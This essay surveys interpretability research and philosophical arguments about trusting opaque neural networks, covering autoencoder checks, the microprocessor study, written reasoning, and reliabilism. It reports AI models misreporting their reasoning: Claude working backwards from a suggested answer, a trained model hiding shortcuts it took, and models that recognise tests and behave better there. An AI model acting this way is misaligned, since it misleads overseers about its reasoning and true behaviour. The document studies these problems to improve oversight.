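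In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but kept some of the autoencoder's parts at or near random values and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to describe, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. In a test of whether researchers could use the features to edit the model's knowledge, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

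These restricted autoencoders could still learn a lot. The mildest restriction let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the autoencoder could also learn when to activate each feature. So the result doesn't show that normal features are random, but a high score on these tests is poor evidence that the network itself uses a feature.

### When two explanations count as the same

If several explanations are acceptable, researchers need to know which of them really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that works according to one also works according to the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so they estimate equivalence from a sample. They take two networks and make variants of each by changing parts that seem to play no role in the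 task. If the networks work in the same way, variants of one should resemble each other no more than they resemble the other network. They score this comparison from 0, when variants of one network always resemble each other more, to about 1, when they do not.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task for which they had written the algorithms. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They used 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks that shared an algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01.

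This fits the idea that explanations come at different levels of detail. Someone who only wants to know whether a network sorts or counts can treat the four sorting algorithms as the same. Similarly, "at least one, but not both" could be a rougher account of the exclusive-or network, accurate enough to give its answers but not its exact outputs.

They also applied the method to sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier studies had found that the Pythia models all use one circuit for this task and that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 use another. The scores matched these findings, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they find to a larger one in the same family. The method's weakness is that making the variants requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and if 85 circuits pass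 the usual check, those parts will differ from one circuit to the next.

### A chip that engineers already understand

Researchers can also try their methods on a system they already understand completely. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Other engineers had photographed the chip's surface and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record every transistor. They had the simulated chip start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

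Engineering students learn that a microprocessor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses small circuits to move or add numbers. The adding circuits consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A successful method should have revealed at least some of this.

| Method from neuroscience | What it found on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling parts one at a time | 1,560 transistors that every game needs, and 186 that only one game needs | No transistor is specific to a game. They belong to general circuits such as adders |
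| Relating activity to a stimulus | Some transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the last pixel | The ones examined have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Grouping parts by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
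| Predicting one region's activity from another's | Some real links between regions | It also missed real links, such as one from the accumulator to the registers |
| Summarizing all activity in six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are true, and some look like published results about the brain, but together they explain far less than an engineering textbook does. Jonas and Kording had complete and nearly noiseless data, so a lack of data can't be the reason.

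This may also apply to neural networks, since some of the methods are nearly the same. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probes, which test whether a simple formula can read some property from a network's activations, are essentially equivalent to an established method for analysing brain scans. Finding information about a word's grammar in some layer may therefore be no more informative than finding transistors that followed the brightness of a pixel.

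The comparison with Jonas and Kording's chip study is weaker for the better circuit studies. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors and checked whether a whole game would start, which involves nearly everything the chip does. They write that the results would have meant more if they had controlled which code the chip was running. Researchers who study language models can get similar control by comparing two prompts that differ in a single name. Jonas and Kording also say it would have helped to know in advance that the chip contained adders. Nanda and colleagues had a similar advantage with their modular addition network, because they knew the task and the relevant mathematics.

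A trained network is also harder to explain than the chip because there may be no neat account to find. The chip certainly had one, since a small team designed it in separate modules.

Korznikov and colleagues built a test case that is closer to a real network. They combined 3,200 known features into artificial activations of only 100 numbers each, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When all the features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, the best kind recovered 43% and the rest between 7% and 9%. All four mostly missed the rare features. Features in real networks may be arranged in a more orderly way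 than in this artificial data, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations quite well without finding the features that make them up.

### Predicting what a network will do

An explanation should also be useful. One could check this, in the spirit of Feynman's test, by giving people an explanation of a network and seeing how well they predict its outputs on new inputs without running it.

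Anyone who can add could predict almost every answer of the modular addition network without knowing anything about rotations. The same is true of any network that does a familiar task well, so predicting its answers on ordinary inputs would mostly show that people know the task. A fair test would have people predict what the network does on inputs it gets wrong, or after somebody removes a part. It would also need a comparison group that had seen examples of the network's behaviour but no explanation.

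By this standard, the result on nested lists from OpenAI's sparse models is unusually good evidence. The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would choose the wrong closing bracket when a list became long enough, and it did. Someone who knew only that the model could close brackets would not have expected this. The evidence for the explanation of how Claude adds 36 and 59 is weaker, because researchers suppressed two features and only one of the suppressions changed the answer as expected.

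The automatic scores that Heap and colleagues studied measure only whether a description predicts when one feature will be active, not what the network will do as a result. Descriptions of features in a model with random weights, whose outputs are useless, scored about as well as descriptions of a trained model's features.

Mehta and colleagues came closer to testing a whole explanation when they had AI agents rebuild their vision program from a short summary. But the agents still had to write a program and run it, and the summary described a program that other agents had written in readable steps. Nobody could write such a summary for most large trained networks.

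### Whether written reasoning is the route

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is in ordinary language and covers a whole answer, while an attribution graph usually covers one token. If it were a reliable account of how the model reached the answer, much of the research on activations would be unnecessary.

The steps a model writes before its answer are worth taking seriously because the model reads its own earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The steps can therefore affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Researchers can test whether a step did by changing it and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to match, the model was relying on that step.

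But the text can also be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round the result down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The attribution graph showed that Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a cosine that would produce it. Someone reading only the written steps would have seen an ordinary calculation with a small error.

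Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop didn't mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

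Some shortcuts were missing from the written reasoning even without the penalty. The reasoning can still help someone looking for signs of trouble, because they can find any shortcut that does appear in it. It is less useful for learning how the model reached a particular answer, because the text doesn't show whether anything was left out.

Each written token comes from its own forward pass, and even a complete and honest text doesn't explain how the model got from one step to the next. If a model writes "the cosine is about 0.8", the reader knows what the next step will use but not where the number came from. The text leaves more unexplained as models do more without writing it down, which Lindsey gave as one reason his team recently changed its priorities.

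### Rules for getting from observations to mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues proposed principles for deciding what a result about the inside of a network shows. They think neuroscientists have already made many of the mistakes that interpretability researchers now risk making. Each principle separates two claims that are easy to confuse, and most of the examples come in pairs, one from brains and one from networks.

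| Question | Why it needs asking |
|---|---|
| How much does the result depend on the method? | The effect of replacing an activation can vary with the replacement and with how researchers measure the effect |
| Is this the right kind of part to study? | In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read information about a task from many neurons together after leaving out the neurons that respond to it individually |
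| Does the system use the information? | Language models can represent grammatical properties that they don't need for their task |
| What does the part do? | Silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch from singing, but after permanent damage to it the bird recovers |
| How do the parts depend on each other? | When researchers briefly silenced one side of a region that prepares movements in mice, its activity recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't |
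| What stays the same elsewhere? | Separately trained autoencoders can find different features but agree on the wider space that those features occupy |

Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to answer all of these questions or to take them in order. An answer to the last question may show that the researchers chose the wrong kind of part at the start, and then they have to work through the questions again.

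Applying the principles would have exposed the worst errors in the analysis of the microprocessor. The transistors that tracked a pixel's brightness carried information that was not directly used to set it, and the ones that only *Donkey Kong* needed were important to the game but had no role specific to it. In neural networks, the question of what role a part plays may be the hardest to answer. When researchers remove an attention head, which is one part of an attention layer, later parts sometimes compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. A small effect from removing a head could therefore mean either that the head does little or that other parts can do its job.

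The proposal helps less with the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. Researchers following it would look for experiments where competing explanations predict different results, as the two readings of h₁ did for the exact output. This should eliminate many candidates, but the process has no defined stopping point and doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will remain.

Like Crook and Kästner, Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a network as only a hypothesis, still in need of separate tests, about the brain or whatever else the network models.

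## The view that a prediction can be trusted without knowing its route

Several philosophers think people can reasonably rely on a prediction without knowing how the network reached it. They think separate tests of the kind Hu and colleagues ask for often matter more than the mechanism inside the network.

People have long relied on tools they didn't understand. Duede (2022) notes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that alchemists used litmus to detect acids centuries before anyone knew about pH. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day could not account for refraction.

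### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the obstacle to learning about the world from a network is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network being a black box.

She starts with Schelling's model, in which mild preferences about neighbours produce segregation. Schelling first ran it with coins on a checkerboard, and programmers have since written many versions. People can learn from the model without knowing which coin moved when, or which programming language a version was written in. But the model alone shows only a possible cause. Many years later, researchers compared it with real cities and found limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause. That evidence improved people's understanding of segregation without making the model more transparent.

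Sullivan accepts that a completely closed box would be useless. If people knew only that mixed boards went in and segregated boards came out, they would learn nothing about why. She thinks networks are more open than this, because engineers know how they trained and tested them and can find out roughly which parts of an input matter most.

She then compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

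| Network | How well it predicts | Evidence connecting it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, from photographs of skin | Better than dermatologists, according to its developers | Strong. Doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to investigate |
| "Deep patient", which predicts 78 medical problems from health records | Raised accuracy by 15% | Mixed. Much is known about some of the diseases and little about others |
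| Sexual orientation, from photographs of faces | With five photographs of each person, scores 91% for men and 83% for women at telling which of two people is gay | Weak. Most of the evidence is against the theory that the developers hoped to support |

Deep Patient did surprisingly badly at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which doctors test for at routine check-ups. The network's developers suspected that, because these tests are so routine, their frequency didn't help to identify patients who would develop the disease. If so, its predictions relied partly on earlier doctors' decisions about whom to test.

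The developers of the third network took its success as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Sullivan is right that studying the weights would not have supplied the missing evidence about hormones. But the network's workings still matter, because what dermatologists know about moles supports the melanoma network only if the network relies on the mole. She mentions an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Until researchers discovered this, they could not tell whether anything known about wolves was relevant to its answers. Connecting a network to existing knowledge of its subject therefore requires some knowledge of what the network relies on, but not of how its layers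 compute it.

### What it takes to explain a prediction

A network can also have a well-supported link to the world and still explain nothing. In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart (2025) considers scientists who have trained an ordinary network and know little about it except that it predicts well. Weyn and colleagues, for example, trained networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading European model, although they had built in almost no knowledge of the weather. Even if such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm, the scientists may not understand why the storm occurred.

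Beisbart combines existing theories of understanding into five conditions:

- There is an explanation, which has to do more than predict. It might contain a law of nature or describe a cause.
- The explanation is largely correct, or at least fits the main facts.
- The scientists accept it.
- They can reason with it, for example about what would have happened if the air had been drier.
- They have good grounds for accepting it.

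The network's forecast amounts to the argument that the atmosphere is in a certain state now, its later state depends on this one in the way the network computes, and so there will be a storm. The second step might contain an unrecognized law of nature or only correlations. The scientists can't tell which, so they have no explanation to accept or reason with.

A conventional weather simulation may have as many steps as a neural network, but its programmers built in the equations of fluid motion, so everybody knows it contains the relevant laws. Beisbart concludes that the main problem is the lack of a description of the network in terms of the weather, rather than opacity in Humphreys's sense. He roughly agrees with Boge that networks do not explain anything by themselves, but allows that one may contain an explanation nobody has found.

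Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" because they had already built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network.

He gives Sullivan a similar reply. Strong evidence that a network tracks a real correlation reduces link uncertainty, but a correlation is not an explanation. A mole's ragged edge may be an excellent sign of cancer without explaining why the cancer developed.

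Even with Chirimuuta's trade-off between prediction and understanding, scientists can use an opaque model to look for causes by running it many times. Knüsel and Baumberger discuss a random forest that reproduced the rise in global temperature when its inputs included human effects on the Earth's energy balance, but not when those effects were left out. This supports the claim that people are causing at least part of the warming, and nobody had to look inside the model. The method works only if the model gets the correlations right and the data include every important cause. Scientists must already know a lot about the subject to judge whether those conditions are met.

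### Finding an idea and justifying it

Philosophers of science have long distinguished between how someone arrives at an idea (*discovery*) and what supports it (*justification*). Duede applies this distinction to neural networks. He argues that if a network only suggests a hypothesis, and scientists then support it by other means, the network's opacity makes no difference to whether they should believe the hypothesis.

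One of his two cases is about knots, which mathematicians study as closed loops in space. They describe knots partly by geometric quantities and partly by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. Davies and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of description were connected. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, far more often than chance. They then found that three of the inputs affected the predictions most.

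The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. A computer search found counterexamples, so they revised the guess and proved that twice the signature is close to the slope, within a margin that depends on other geometric properties of the knot. The proof doesn't mention the network and would be equally valid if the network had been guessing.

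In the other case, DeVries and colleagues divided the ground around large earthquakes into blocks and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock within a year. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions.

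This case is less clear-cut than the knot case. Matching the network's predictions shows only that the three quantities summarize the network. As Duede says, to justify a theory that uses them, geophysicists have to test it on real aftershocks and show that it makes physical sense.

He also accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat the output itself as the finding, as with a medical diagnosis. Even in discovery, opacity can lead researchers to spend years on a hint that came from a flaw in the data, though this would waste their time rather than leave them with an unsupported belief.

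### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now provides more striking examples, because AI systems find proofs as well as conjectures. One concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* explains that n points in a line give n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives somewhat more, and Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. An OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements that do much better.

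Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step against fixed rules. Because the program checks only the proof, the result is the same whether an AI system found the proof through deep insight or after a million failed attempts.

Several recent results have proofs in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* includes one on games for two players who share entangled quantum particles. It shows that if the players can't be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning many parallel rounds falls exponentially with the number of rounds. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that he had spent a couple of years of graduate school on this problem before OpenAI's result.

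The check has limits, because someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means, and everyone relies on the checking program. But that program is the same for every proof and far simpler than the network. Mathematicians can also study the proof to learn why the theorem is true, even if they never learn how the network produced the proof.

Most predictions don't come with anything like a proof. A patient's scan doesn't logically imply a diagnosis, so no program can check the diagnosis line by line.

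### Trusting a method because of its record

For such cases, Durán and Formanek propose *computational reliabilism* in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They developed it for computer simulations, which may also have too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue that people can gain knowledge from an opaque process if it is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the program against its equations and against data, agreement between different models, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert judgement.

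Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, use similar reasoning to decide when astronomers should trust opaque methods. They focus on the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide group of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019. The telescopes record only a small part of the information needed for an image, so software has to fill in the rest, and many different images fit the data. Producing an image is also slow. The 2019 image came from observations in 2017, and the image from the 2018 observations didn't appear until 2024. Machine learning could speed this up, but astronomers would want to be sure it wasn't adding false details to the image.

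The search for asteroids in old photographs from the Hubble Space Telescope is an easier case. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used their answers to train a network. It flagged 2,487 more possible trails, and experts confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody needed to know how the network recognized a trail, because people could look at the photographs themselves. They did need to check, since almost a third of the trails it flagged remained unconfirmed.

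Doboszewski and Elder set four conditions for black hole imaging:

- The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers must keep track of biases that their choices could introduce.
- They must first test the method in areas that other methods have already explored.
- In new areas, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

The first three conditions are enough for monitoring a black hole that astronomers have already imaged at a similar resolution. The fourth must also hold for images sharper than any made before. If the conditions hold, they see little reason to insist on methods that people can interpret.

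One of Doboszewski and Elder's examples shows that a transparent method can be less trustworthy than an opaque one. PRIMO, a machine-learning method, learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots and produced an image about twice as sharp as the 2019 image. It doesn't use a deep network, so its steps are easier to follow. But Doboszewski and Elder don't rely on the extra detail, because no independent method can confirm it.

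The simulations that PRIMO relies on are also a concern. No single simulation of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy passes all 11 tests against observations, and astronomers can't tell whether the physics, the measurements or the calculations are at fault. Someone could follow every step PRIMO takes and still get a wrong image if the simulations were wrong.

### Doctors are hard to read too

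Søgaard asks whether human judgment is any more transparent. He imagines a doctor, Mary, who has seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. Eric, who has bushy eyebrows, comes to her because his breathing is shallow and infrequent at night, and she diagnoses sleep apnoea. Eric notices her looking at his eyebrows and suspects they influenced the diagnosis. Mary may not know whether they did, since people are often wrong about their own motives.

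Søgaard says it would take a mind reader to find out, whereas engineers could in theory print out every step of a network's computation. They could also keep a complete record of the network's training, but nobody has such a record of Mary's life. He concludes that, in practice, networks are less opaque than people.

The printout would be as hard to read as any other. A more useful advantage is that engineers can rerun the network on a photograph of Eric with thinner eyebrows and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can't test Mary this way, because she can form a first impression of Eric only once.

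But Mary can give reasons. If she points to Eric's breathing, another doctor can judge whether it supports the diagnosis, even if the eyebrows were what actually swayed her. Duede thinks trust in experts depends on this kind of checking. A physicist can rely on a theorem without following the proof, but only because some mathematician has checked it. If nobody can examine the reasons for a network's prediction, we can't trust it in the same way.

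Duede argues that networks also differ from instruments. A radioactive particle physically causes a charge in a Geiger counter, and scientists know the principles behind a simulation. Neither is true of a network's output. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but on a basis that philosophers have yet to work out.

This contrast with experts holds for networks that output only a label or a number. Language models can also write down reasons, which may be good even if they didn't influence the answer. A doctor could check a model's stated reasons for a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, just as a colleague could check Mary's reasons.

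### When a good record is not enough

Two methods can answer every tested case correctly and still disagree about a new one. On the four inputs of the exclusive-or function, the three-line network from the textbook gives the same answers as the formula "subtract one input from the other and ignore the sign". For the inputs 2 and 0, however, the network returns 0 and the formula returns 2. Anyone who knows how both compute their answers can predict this disagreement, which their results on the original four inputs don't show.

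Duede points out that engineers face this problem on a large scale, since training can produce many networks that do equally well on test data but differently in use. In many fields, extreme events are also more common than a limited sample suggests, so a test may include too few of them. He concludes that test results alone can't justify trust in a network.

Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that researchers trained on simulated universes to estimate, from a single galaxy, how much matter its universe contains. The model was accurate to within about 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Because the model was opaque, the researchers couldn't easily tell whether it had relied on quirks of the first set.

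The four conditions for black hole imaging address this problem mainly by restricting when astronomers rely on a network. This is sensible, but it means the network mostly saves time on work that other methods could do or check. Where no other method exists, a network's good record elsewhere is a much weaker reason to trust its output.

Language models pose a further problem because they may behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in one out of 100 real tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well in all of those. In 1,000 tests, it would do something harmful about once instead of ten times. Its developers would think it ten times safer than it is, and running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that wrong estimate.

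Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized some of its tests, although its written output didn't show it. A model that recognizes a test may not act differently, but its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic or by monitoring the model in real use. They can also look for signs of recognition in its activations, as Anthropic did, which requires knowing something about the inside of the model but not its whole route to an output.

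### When people need to know the route

People can check the result itself for asteroid trails, knots and machine-checked proofs, so they don't need to know how the network reached it. Scientists who want to explain a storm or a disease do need to know, unless they find the explanation some other way.

The reasons for a prediction sometimes matter even if it is accurate. US courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder contrast this with astronomy, where a biased result is unlikely to do anyone serious harm. A defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision, and in particular that race was not among them. A record of accurate predictions can't show that, because a program could use race and still be accurate.

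In other cases, knowing a small part of the route may be enough to judge whether to trust a prediction. If a hospital used Deep Patient to decide whom to test, the network would begin to influence the testing decisions it seems to have relied on, and its earlier accuracy would no longer be a good guide to its future accuracy. The hospital could foresee this problem without understanding the network's computation, as long as it knew that the network was using those decisions.
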